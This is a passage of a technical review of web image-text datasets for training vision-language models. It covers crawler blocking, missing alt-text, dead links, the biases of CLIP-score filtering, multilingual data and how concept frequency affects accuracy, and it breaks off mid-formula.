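A website can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may not fetch. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 9.5% barred CCBot entirely and 10.6% barred OpenAI's crawler. OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 25.2% of the top thousand sites, 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

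Less popular sites block crawlers less often. According to HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly survey of millions of websites, 3.5% of desktop sites mentioned CCBot in robots.txt in 2025, up from 2.7% a year earlier. Some of those sites may mention it to allow it.

Crawler blocking probably explains little of what is missing from today's datasets. CommonPool's metadata ends in November 2022, and the wave of blocking began after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler would respect robots.txt. Blocking matters more for the next crawl, and it may affect educational material more than shop pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a set of web text chosen for its educational quality, came from sites that by August 2025 no longer let CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, fetch those pages. Still, a random sample of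 a recent Common Crawl release had roughly the same mix of subjects as the popular web, so the losses haven't yet changed the archive's overall mix much. The subject categories are too broad to show what museums or herbaria do.

The most recent measurement suggests that Common Crawl misses far more sites by not visiting them than by being blocked. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry in October 2026 and reached 7,787 working sites. Of these, 5,777 (74%) were absent from Common Crawl's lists for July to September. Only about 160 of the absent sites (2.75%) blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the listed sites.

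A dataset that pools many years of crawls, as CommonPool does, covers more of the web than three months of crawling, and many of the unlisted sites may be tiny. The true share of blocking sites is probably higher than 2.75%, because Lawenda could not detect sites that refuse crawlers at the network level instead of in robots.txt. Even a share several times as large would leave most of the gap unexplained. A specialist's site about leafhoppers, with few links pointing to it, seems more likely to be missing because Common Crawl never reached it than because its owner objected.

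### Alt-text is written for other readers

On the pages that HTTP Archive (2025) surveyed, 13 to 14% of images had no alt-text and another 30% had an empty one, so about 44% could not yield an image-text pair. Only about 1% had an alt-text of 100 characters or more.

Science sites may be slightly better than most at providing alt-text. In 2025, WebAIM found 14% fewer accessibility errors than average on science home pages and 40% more on shopping pages, but these counts cover errors of every kind, not just missing alt-text.

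Few journals ask for or publish detailed alt-text. *Open access journals lack image accessibility guidelines* (2024) reports that, in a random sample of 300 English-language journals, none of the 289 with author guidelines mentioned alt-text in them. In *Figure accessibility in journals*, Crane, Nguyen and Lam examined 1,250 articles from 250 journals and found detailed alt-text that met accessibility guidelines in only three journals, all in disability research. Even researchers who study accessibility and the design of computer interfaces rarely write alt-text. *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications* (2022) reports that a search of more than 25,000 of their papers found valid alt-text in 899.

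Better compliance would help less than one might hope, because good alt-text leaves out much of what an expert model needs. UCL Press' *Alt text author guidelines* tell authors to describe the image in plain language and say there is no need to repeat the figure caption. This is good advice for a blind reader, who hears the caption as well. But the caption is where the author wrote the diagnosis, and a dataset builder who collects only alt-text never sees it. These invented examples show the difference:

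| Picture | Helpful alt-text | What an expert would record |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy slide | Microscope image of pink and purple tissue | Invasive ductal carcinoma, haematoxylin and eosin stain |
| Beetle | Small green beetle on a leaf | *Cassida viridis*, adult |
| Farmland from space | Patchwork of fields seen from above | Sentinel-2, near-infrared composite, irrigated maize |

A model trained on the middle column could learn to tell a microscope slide from a field, but the text would give it little basis for telling one carcinoma from another. Shops and news sites, which write alt-text partly for search engines, have no reason to name a stain or a sensor either. *ChatEarthNet* (2024) notes that few image-text pairs on the web describe satellite images in detail.

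### Addresses that stop working

Datasets released as lists of web addresses keep shrinking. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues wanted to build their DataConcept dataset from DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs. By September 2024 they could download only 79% of it, so they drew a new sample of 128 million pairs from the full pool of 12.8 billion. Two groups that report training on the medium pool may therefore have used noticeably different data.

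DataComp came out in April 2023, so the pool lost 21% of its pictures in about 17 months, or roughly 15% a year. If that rate has held, about 55% are still available in late 2026. The true share may be higher, because the loss may have slowed, since the least stable addresses tend to disappear first, and some downloads probably failed for temporary reasons.

An average loss of 21% understates the risk to rare subjects, because their pictures are often all on one site. If ten photographs of an insect are on ten unrelated sites, the expected loss is about two, and the chance of losing all ten is close to zero. If all ten are on one enthusiast's site, they disappear together when the owner stops paying for it, and at the same rate of loss the chance of that is about one in five.

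## What do automatic quality filters throw away?

Filtering by CLIP score works when a low score means a bad caption. But a score can also be low because CLIP doesn't know the subject, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### Correct pairs with low scores

Here are two invented pairs, judged against the cut-off of 0.243 that the DataComp team used with the larger CLIP model:

| Picture | Text | CLIP score | Result |
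|---|---|---|---|
| Histology slide (stained tissue under a microscope) | "Invasive ductal carcinoma, haematoxylin and eosin stain" | 0.19 | Discarded |
| Stock photo | "Smiling woman drinking coffee in an office" | 0.31 | Kept |

Both captions are correct. The judging model was trained on many office photos, so its vectors for the second pair lie close together. It was trained on few tissue slides, so its image encoder may place this one near patterned fabric, and its text encoder may represent "ductal" only roughly. The slide would probably get a similar score with the wrong diagnosis. Lowering the cut-off to 0.18 would keep the slide, along with every mismatched pair that scores between 0.18 and 0.243.

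The filtering model's blind spots become gaps in the dataset, and a model trained on that dataset is likely to have the same blind spots. If someone then uses the new model as a filter, the gaps carry over again. Hong and colleagues think the CLIP filter may partly reproduce the mix of OpenAI's training set, which nobody outside the company can check.

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* that OpenAI's CLIP does badly on subjects that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. A filter built on CLIP will presumably drop good image-text pairs about these subjects.

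Some bad pairs also score too high. According to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), CLIP reads printed words so well that an image can score highly just because it contains the words of its caption, even if they don't describe what it shows. The proposed fix is to mirror each image before scoring it. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored images, so it reads reversed words badly but still recognises objects. If a builder keeps a fixed share of the pool, as the DataComp team did, each bad pair that gets in this way pushes out another pair.

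### An audit of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues measured which pairs this filter removes. They applied the same model and cut-off to the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool, which left 3.84 million pairs. They then compared groups by pass rate, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps.

CommonPool doesn't record who is in a picture, so they had to impute the groups, meaning that software guessed them:

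- They searched the texts for identity words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman".
- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and studied about 11,000 that contained exactly one face. As a check, they also compared these faces with a reference database whose subjects had reported their own gender and race.
- They detected the language of 100,000 texts and looked up the country codes and server locations of websites.

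| Group | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% | 70% |
| English text | 48% | 52% |
| Text in other languages | about 20% | about 80% |
| One face, closest to men in the reference database | 28% | 72% |
| One face, closest to women in the reference database | 25% | 75% |

The figure for other languages can be calculated from the two above it, because 35.5% of the texts were in English. Pairs whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than pairs with other identity words.

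A group's share of the filtered data is its original share times its pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate. English's share therefore grows from 35.5% to about 57%. Among images with one face, Rekognition labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for this pattern, in which groups that are scarce in the raw data lose a larger share of their pairs. It also held for many languages, and for age and gender together. Women over 20 were scarcer than men of that age and passed less often, and the same was true of boys compared with girls among children and teenagers.

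Exclusion amplification did not hold for race. Faces that the software matched to white people made up 66.8% of the sample but had the second-lowest pass rate, and faces matched to Black people had the highest. The gender gap was small, at 2.7 points on about 5,500 faces in the reference check and 3.8 points with Rekognition.

The geographical pattern is stronger. The web domains with the highest pass rates were mostly from Western countries, while those with the lowest were mostly from elsewhere. American and British news sites did better than other countries' news sites. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gap shrank and sometimes disappeared, which means that much of it comes from language. Among types of site, stock-photo agencies had the highest pass rate, 20 points above the next category.

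These figures don't prove that the losses came from the filter misjudging good pairs. Hong and colleagues note that some groups' pictures may come from sites with worse alt-text, in which case a fair filter would also discard more of them. Separating the two explanations requires changing the language while keeping the picture the same.

### What English-only data costs a model

Filtering by CLIP score produces a mostly English dataset, even if the builder doesn't intend it. Gadre and colleagues sorted 1.28 billion image-text pairs by score and found that higher-scoring pairs were more often in English.

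In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured what a model loses when it is trained only on English data. They used WebLI, a large collection of web images and text, in three versions: the English pairs alone, all pairs in their original languages, and all pairs with the non-English text machine-translated into English. They trained three SigLIP models on each version, showing each model 10 billion pairs.

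| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing a photo's country, with a probe trained on up to 25 photos per country | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

Of these tests, the landmark test is closest to the problem of rare subjects, because a landmark is a specific thing whose name most web pages never mention. In one example, the English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada.

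The last row is the most useful for diagnosis because the probe was about 14 points less accurate on the English-only model. The image encoder had therefore failed to learn visual differences between countries, and better class names could not fix this.

The losses also fell unevenly by income. On Dollar Street, which records each household's monthly income, the English-only model classified 29.9% of the pictures correctly for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest. Training on the translated data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so most of the gap has other causes. Filtering that does better on the usual measures may not narrow it. Among the models Gadre and colleagues trained, those with higher average accuracy on Dollar Street had a larger gap between their average accuracy and their accuracy for the worst-served income group.

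Pouget and colleagues had filtered by language, so they repeated the comparison with a quality filter added. This filter used a model trained on data in many languages and discarded about 60% of the pairs. Training on the translated data still gave better results on landmarks and household items and worse results on ImageNet.

They conclude that developers should stop training on English-only data. For most uses the case for this is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy rose 1.4 points on household items but fell 2.1 points on ImageNet. Developers can also mix the two kinds of data. A mixture of five parts English to one part translated global data scored 46.4% on landmarks, 2.6 points better than English alone, and 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as English alone.

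### Translating captions before filtering

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of language from that of caption quality. They translated every caption in DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs into English with an open translation model, scored all the pairs again, and compared the top 20% before and after translation. About 40 million of the pairs already had English captions.

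| | Originally English | Originally another language |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | about 40 million | about 88 million |
| Top 20% by original text | 14.9 million (37%) | 10.7 million (12%) |
| Top 20% by translated text | 11.0 million (28%) | 14.6 million (17%) |

The filter kept about 3.9 million more pairs from other languages, although the images had not changed. It had therefore rejected at least that many because of the language of their text. These included pairs about things that seldom have English captions, such as the kiji, Japan's national bird.

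Even after translation into English, only 17% of pairs from other languages passed the filter, compared with 28% of English pairs. Some of the non-English captions may be worse, and bad translation explains part of the remaining gap. When Nguyen and colleagues translated captions into English and back, Russian captions kept most of their meaning (a similarity of 0.86), but Irish captions scored 0.24 and Chechen captions 0.06.

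Training on the recovered pairs also improved accuracy. Models trained on the translated selection reached 32.9% on ImageNet, against 31.6% for the original selection. Combining the two raised accuracy to 33.6%. When training ran ten times as long, the combination reached 45.6%, against 41.4% for the original selection. Translating the captions of pairs the filter had already chosen, without scoring the pool again, lowered accuracy to 30.4%, so the gain depended on selecting different pairs.

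This seems to contradict Pouget and colleagues, whose English-only models were better on ImageNet. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million English pairs after filtering and had to repeat them many times, so any new pair was valuable. A company with billions of English pairs gains less from adding pairs in other languages.

There is one hint that translation helps with expert subjects. With the same share of the pool kept, it improved results on 28 of the 38 DataComp tests, and two tests of satellite and aerial images were among those that improved most. It isn't clear why, and after ten times as much training, the selections made with and without translation tied on average.

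Translation removes only the language barrier. It doesn't help an English caption about ductal carcinoma, because the judging model can't recognize the term in any language. Nguyen (2026) concludes more broadly in the dissertation *Data as Foundation* that aggressive filters tend to overfit to existing benchmarks and systematically exclude valuable data.

### Why filtering helps anyway

Discarding a good pair has a cost, but so does training on a bad one. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove how large the second cost is in a simplified setting. Each picture $x$ and each text $\tilde{x}$ is a list of numbers, built from some content plus random noise:

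$$x = Uz + \xi, \qquad \tilde{x} = \tilde{U}\tilde{z} + \tilde{\xi}$$

The content $z$ has $r$ components, the matrices $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ turn content into pictures and texts, and $\xi$ and $\tilde{\xi}$ are the noise. With probability $\eta$ a pair is matched, and its picture and text have the same content. Otherwise their contents are drawn independently, as if the caption came from another web page. The model has to recover $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ from $n$ pairs.

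Without filtering, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

This is because training effectively averages the products of picture numbers and text numbers over all pairs. Mismatched pairs contribute nothing on average, so the signal shrinks to a fraction $\eta$ of its full size. The random error stays at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the ratio of the two gives the formula.

A perfect filter would leave $\eta n$ pairs, all of them matched, and an error of $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$. Pareek and colleagues prove that an imperfect filter can do as well, up to constants. Their procedure has three steps:

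1. Train a teacher model on half of the pairs, bad ones included.
2. Score the other half with the teacher and keep the pairs above a threshold.
3. Train the final model on what is left.

If a quarter of the pairs are matched, the error is $4/\sqrt{n}$ without filtering and $2/\sqrt{n}$ with it, so a developer without a filter would need four times as many pairs to reach the same error. This factor is $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of pairs that are matched, so filtering helps more as the data get worse.

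When $\eta$ is below roughly $1/r^2$, the error with filtering no longer depends on $\eta$. Some mismatched pairs have similar contents by chance, such as a photo of one beach with a caption about another. These pairs score high, pass the filter, and are useful.

The theorem also weakens the circularity objection, because a teacher can successfully filter the same noisy data it learned from, without outside help, if the errors are random.

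But the guarantee does not extend to rare subjects, for two reasons. First, whether a pair is matched in the model is random and does not depend on its content, whereas captions on the web are presumably wrong more often for insects that few people can identify than for sofas. Second, all $r$ components of the content vary equally, so the model contains no rare subjects that a teacher could miss.

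Extending this setting slightly shows how a filter can discard correctly captioned images of a rare subject. Suppose $r$ is 16 and there is little noise, as in one of the paper's simulations. Matched pairs then score 16 on average and mismatched pairs 0, and a threshold of 8 keeps about 95% of the matched pairs and about 2% of the mismatched ones. Now suppose that one component stands for tissue slides, and that the teacher was trained on too few slides to learn it. A correctly captioned slide whose content lies entirely in that component scores close to 0, like the average mismatched pair, so the filter discards it.

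Filtering may still be worthwhile on average, since losing one component in 16 hardly changes the overall error. But it fails completely for anyone who needs the model to recognise slides. Pareek and colleagues warn that filtering can also worsen bias by selecting some subpopulations more than others.

### Letting a model filter its own data

Nicolicioiu and colleagues reply to the circularity problem by doing without an outside judge. In their method, which they call self-filtering, the model in training also does the scoring:

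1. Train a new CLIP model on the whole, unfiltered pool for a while.
2. Score every pair with the model as it now stands, and mark the top 30%.
3. Add a second copy of the marked pairs to the pool, and draw the next round's training data from the result.
4. Train further on this mixture, then score everything again.

Unlike an ordinary filter, this method never removes a pair from the pool. The enlarged pool is 1.3 times the size of the original, so in each round the model trains on an unmarked pair about 1/1.3, or 77%, as often as it would without any filtering, and on a marked pair about 154% as often. A histology slide wrongly left unmarked in every round therefore loses about a quarter of its exposure, whereas a hard cut-off would have removed it entirely. A later round can also mark the slide if the model has learned something about slides by then.

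They tested the method on the 11.49 million pairs that they could still download from DataComp's smallest pool. Every model in this comparison saw about 102 million pairs, repeats included:

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scores highest | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Those pairs mixed with everything | 9.8% | 19.6% |
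| Self-filtering, top 30% | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| New model trained on self-filtering's final mixture | 9.9% | 19.7% |

Self-filtering did about as well as filtering with a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs. The gains on ImageNet are small but larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.1 points. The averages vary by about a point between runs, so the differences between the mixtures there mean little. The second row shows worse results than using no filter, probably because the model trained on the same small set so many times. In a further test on 128 million pairs, self-filtering again beat both the unfiltered pool and the strict selection.

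Nobody knows yet whether this holds for billions of pairs. The experiment also did not test rare subjects, where the method should differ most from a fixed filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that telling hard pairs from noisy ones remains unsolved. Their model, like any other, does poorly on both at first, and it may never see enough slides to improve on them.

*LACON* (2026), a paper on image generation, keeps almost all the raw data and gives the generator the quality scores as labels, so that it learns what good and bad pictures look like. The paper argues that strict filtering reduces a model's exposure to rare concepts.

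### Losses of expert images

No published study appears to have measured how many expert images a quality filter removes. The evidence so far concerns social groups, languages and regions. Hong and colleagues came closest by comparing types of website, but a category such as education includes worksheets as well as microscope slides.

The LAION counts of satellite and pathology pictures don't show whether the web lacks such pictures or a filter removed them. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes an image generator, has the same limitation. Its developers cut about 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion, found that the web data still had few examples of rare objects, and added pairs to cover them.

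The size of the loss isn't obvious in advance, because stock-photo agencies also sell microscope and satellite pictures, and their image-text pairs pass filters more often than any others. A filter might keep a fair number of expert images, mainly those with generic captions such as "cancer cells under a microscope", and discard the ones whose captions name the diagnosis. Counting images alone wouldn't reveal that loss.

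A direct test would take little compute because it doesn't require training a model. Someone could take a few thousand pathology images with captions written by specialists, score each pair with the larger CLIP model, and count how many score above 0.243. Repeating this with equally careful captions of everyday photographs would show how much of the loss comes from the subject.

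## Do models do worse on concepts they saw less often?

On average, accuracy rises with concept frequency, the number of image-text pairs in the training set that show or mention a concept. But frequency is a much weaker predictor of accuracy on any single concept. Most of the evidence is correlational, because changing the frequencies means training a new model each time.

### Counting a concept in captions and in images

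Nobody has labelled the pictures in LAION, so researchers have to search for each concept. The easiest way is to look for its name in the captions. A search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, and it misses captions that contain only "Panthera tigris".

Parashar and colleagues used language models to reduce both kinds of error:

1. They asked ChatGPT for the common ways of naming a concept.
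2. They collected every caption that contained one of those names.
3. They gave each caption to Llama 2, an open language model, together with a definition of the concept, and dropped the caption if the model answered that it referred to something else.

This method needs only the text of a dataset, which takes up about 60 gigabytes for LAION-400M, compared with about 10 terabytes with the images. A concept's name can have more than one meaning. "Samoyed", for example, is a breed of dog and also a people of Siberia. To check the third step, they looked at 32 pairs per concept and reworded the definitions until more than 85% of the captions they kept were relevant. They could not estimate how many relevant captions the search had missed.

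Wen and colleagues used simpler rules, such as ignoring captions with the word "truck" when counting rams. Their counts agreed closely with those of Parashar and colleagues on most test sets, but not on a set of textures, whose names are vaguer than those of objects.

Even a perfect count of the captions that mention a concept would not give the number of pictures that show it, because a caption can name something that isn't in the picture. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched LAION for named people and art styles and found them in only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned them. Captions also leave out what is obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that "green banana" is a likelier phrase than "yellow banana", presumably because people mention a colour when it is unusual, so counting phrases would wrongly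 suggest that most bananas are green.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, therefore searched the pictures as well as the captions. They ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on every training picture, gave it a GPT-4-written description of each concept, and kept only tags with a probability of at least 0.7. They set the threshold high to avoid false tags, knowing that they would lose some true ones. An image-text pair counts toward a concept's matched frequency only if both the caption search and the tagger find the concept.

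The lost tags probably matter most for rare concepts, which the tagger may not recognise either. This method gives a frequency of zero in LAION-400M for the red-necked grebe, a widespread water bird that almost certainly appears in some of the 400 million pairs.

### How long is the tail?

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets, which ranged in size from Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million pairs, to LAION-400M. They took the concepts from 17 test sets for classification, two for matching captions to pictures, and eight for image generation. In every training set, more than two thirds of the concepts had an almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the dataset. The full number of rare concepts must be larger, since the list includes only concepts that were already in a test.

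Concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in the others. The correlation between two datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 (Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (Conceptual 12M and YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photos), where 1 would mean the frequencies rose and fell exactly together. These datasets have very different rules for keeping an image-text pair, so much of the imbalance probably comes from what people photograph and post.

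Capping the common concepts still leaves many others with few pairs. Parashar and colleagues looked at the published statistics of MetaCLIP, the public version of OpenAI's capped search. Its terms averaged about 1,200 pairs each, but more than half had fewer than 50, including "gyromitra", a fungus, and "poke bonnet", an old style of hat. Some terms also overlap, so a concept with two names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", can get twice the cap.

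Many of the pairs that do exist teach little, because image and text don't match. Udandarao and colleagues marked a pair as mismatched if none of their concepts appeared in both its caption and its picture. They then judged 200 random pairs by eye from four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Mismatched, by automatic search | Mismatched, by eye |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of attractive images | 14.3% | not checked |
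| Conceptual Captions | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Conceptual 12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

LAION-400M probably does best because its builders had already filtered it by CLIP score. The automatic search wrongly marks a pair as mismatched if it contains nothing from the list of 4,029 concepts. This barely affects these totals but would affect an expert field, where a tissue slide with an accurate diagnosis in its caption would probably count as an error.

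### Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points

Udandarao and colleagues then compared matched frequency with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. They grouped concepts of similar frequency into bins and averaged the accuracy within each bin. Plotted against the logarithm of the frequency, the averages lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

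Here $f(c)$ is the frequency of concept $c$, and $b$ is the number of points that accuracy rises when the frequency is ten times as high. Their results by bin, averaged over the classification tests, give a value for $b$:

| Matched pairs in the training set | LAION-400M, smaller model (ViT-B/32) | LAION-400M, larger model (ViT-L/14) | Conceptual 12M, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 47.4% | 60.4% | 16.5% |
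| 1 to 10 | 46.4% | 58.9% | 25.6% |
| 10 to 100 | 50.5% | 62.4% | 32.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 56.0% | 67.6% | 45.7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.0% | 76.7% | 57.1% |

For the smaller LAION-400M model, accuracy rises from 46.4% to 65.0% over three tenfold increases in concept frequency, so $b$ is about 6.2 percentage points per tenfold increase. It is about 5.9 for the larger LAION-400M model and 10.5 for the model trained on Conceptual 12M.

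If the line also described the effect of adding pairs, a concept with 10 pairs would need 90 more to gain 6.2 points, 900 more for the next 6.2, and 9,000 more for the 6.2 after that. A gain of 25 points would take about four tenfold steps, or roughly 10,000 times as many pairs. The paper's title calls this "exponential data" because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of pairs by the same factor.

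The line is only an approximation. For the smaller LAION-400M model, the three steps are 4.1, 5.4 and 9.0 points, so accuracy rises faster among the more frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues write that accuracy is significantly lower on concepts with no matched pairs (the first row). This is true for Conceptual 12M, but the two LAION-400M models do at least as well on these concepts as on those with 1 to 10 pairs. The search may have missed some pairs, as it seems to have done with the grebe, or the models may have learned enough from related concepts.

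Accuracy also dips for some very frequent concepts in the two Conceptual datasets. Udandarao and colleagues suspect the cause is ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear", and broad ones such as "dog", which a model can confuse with the names of particular breeds.

The pattern also held with other prompts, when concepts were counted only in captions or only in images, and for models trained with two modified versions of CLIP's loss. It was similar for 24 image generators, but the main measure for those was an automatic score of how attractive the pictures were, which is weak evidence about whether they showed the right thing. In a small, more direct test, six volunteers compared portraits generated by Stable Diffusion with real photographs of 360 people. The portraits were more often accurate for people whose names were more frequent in the training captions.

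Caption counts lead to the same picture. Parashar and colleagues split the classes of each test set into the rarest fifth and the rest, and tested an open CLIP model of the smaller size:

| Training set | ImageNet, rarest fifth | ImageNet, other classes | Nine test sets, rarest fifth | Nine test sets, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 55.2% | 64.8% | 52.5% | 65.7% |
| LAION-2B | 61.0% | 68.0% | 58.4% | 68.6% |

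The night snake is one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION-400M. Chat assistants of the time, GPT-4V and LLaVA, did not recognise it in a picture, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL could not draw it. OpenAI's CLIP also did worse on the classes that are rare in LAION. Its training data are private, but presumably many of the same classes are rare there too.

### Near-copies of the test pictures

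A frequent concept has more training pictures, so some of them are more likely to look almost exactly like the test photographs. The slope could therefore reflect these near-copies and have little to do with frequency itself.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) showed that models classify test pictures more accurately when the training data contains near-copies of them. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine similarity of their CLIP image vectors. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet classes, a model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the drawings whose nearest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in LAION.

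They then removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left 199 million pairs, and trained new models after deleting 50, 100 or 150 million of these. Deleting the pictures most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on it much faster than deleting pictures at random. Deleting the least similar ones lowered accuracy only a little until 100 million pairs were left.

One study deleted a LAION picture only if it was more similar to some test image than any ImageNet training photograph was, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so training pictures that closely resemble test images explain only part of CLIP's success.

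Udandarao and colleagues used the same method as a control. They took a model trained on the 150 million pairs left after the 50 million pictures most similar to the test data were deleted, and plotted its accuracy against concept frequency in those pairs. Accuracy was much lower than before, but it still rose with the logarithm of the frequency.

According to the paper's appendix, this control removed only the pictures closest to ImageNet's validation photographs. Pictures resembling those in the other 16 classification sets, which include birds, flowers and aircraft, may well have stayed in.

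The study's other control used SynthCI-30M, a training set of 30 million AI-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Accuracy still rose with concept frequency, so the trend can't come only from some peculiarity of web pages, such as popular subjects tending to have better captions.

Neither control accounts for difficulty. Many of the rarest concepts come from test sets of things that look alike, such as aircraft models, bird species and dog breeds. An Airbus A310 is hard to tell from an Airbus A300 no matter how many photographs a model has trained on. If rare concepts are harder on average, the slope overstates how much extra image-text pairs would help.

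### A test made of rare classes

Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a classification test of 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The median frequency is 97.5 matched pairs. The mean is 1,096 because a few concepts are much more common, such as the eel, with 7,907.

The pictures came from Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and only those from after January 2023 were accepted, to reduce overlap with the training sets. Outliers and duplicates were removed automatically, and the rest were checked by hand. The final set has about 130,000 pictures, with the same number for each class.

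They ran 40 CLIP models on this test and on ImageNet. Five of them show the range:

| Training data | Image encoder | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 79.2% | 63.0% |
| DataComp's pool with a trained filter | ViT-H/14, larger | 83.4% | 71.9% |

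The paper's main text reports losses of up to 20 points, but in its full results, 26 of the 40 models lose more than that. The losses range from 11.5 points, for the model in the last row, to 36.8 points, for a mid-sized model trained on CommonPool.

The gap between ImageNet and Let It Wag! accuracy is smaller for better models. Among the larger ones, accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet. The choice of training data also matters far more for the rare classes. With the same image encoder, training on DataComp-1B instead of OpenAI's dataset gave 17.7 points more on Let It Wag! and 3.7 points more on ImageNet.

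The comparison with ImageNet again mixes rarity with difficulty, because many of the 290 classes are birds, snakes and aircraft that look alike. A fairer comparison would use classes that look equally alike but are common on the web, and it would probably show a smaller drop.

### Why CLIP is less biased than an ordinary classifier

Wen and colleagues found a much weaker link across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ranked the classes by frequency in the training captions and by accuracy, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The rankings agreed only loosely for CLIP models, and less so for models trained on more data. They agreed much more closely for supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. CLIP models also did not favour frequent classes in their predictions.

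The rarest classes show that accuracy is only loosely linked to how often a concept appears in the training captions. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten captions in YFCC-15M. For 12 of these classes, a CLIP model trained on that dataset classified at least half of the pictures correctly. Its average accuracy over the 29 classes was about 48%, while the three YFCC-15M models that Udandarao and colleagues tested scored 32 to 38% on ImageNet as a whole.

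Results varied widely among three classes with a single caption each, with 72% for the potter's wheel, 22% for the Sussex spaniel and 6% for the curly-coated retriever. The likely reason is that the two dog breeds are harder to distinguish from other classes, since more than a hundred ImageNet classes are dogs and few look like a potter's wheel. The count may also have missed some captions.

Wen and colleagues trace CLIP's robustness to its batches, which contain only a few of the dominant classes at a time. A supervised classifier lacks this protection because it compares each picture with every class on its list. A picture of a sofa slightly lowers the scores of all the other classes, including the night snake. If one picture in 100,000 shows a night snake, training lowers that class's score 99,999 times for every time it raises the score, and the classifier learns to almost never give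 that answer.

In a batch of 1,024 image-text pairs, CLIP training pulls each caption towards its own picture and pushes it away from the other 1,023, whether the caption describes a night snake or a sofa. Night snake captions are only pushed away from pictures in the batches that contain them. But because fewer batches contain them, the model trains on night snakes less often.

They tested this on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs about 450,000 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text, so both kinds of model could train on the same pictures. A batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. A supervised classifier trained on random subsets of classes was no more biased towards frequent classes than a CLIP model trained on simple captions such as "a photo of a sofa". Subsets of about 100 classes worked best. Fuller captions, which included the photo's description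 and tags as well as its title, made CLIP less biased and more accurate.

### Averages and single classes

Udandarao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues can both be right, partly because averaging over many classes hides the differences between them. Let $b$ be the slope, $s$ the spread (standard deviation) of $\log_{10} f$ across classes, and $d$ the spread in accuracy from everything other than frequency. If each point on the plot is an average over $n$ classes of similar frequency, the correlation between frequency and accuracy is roughly

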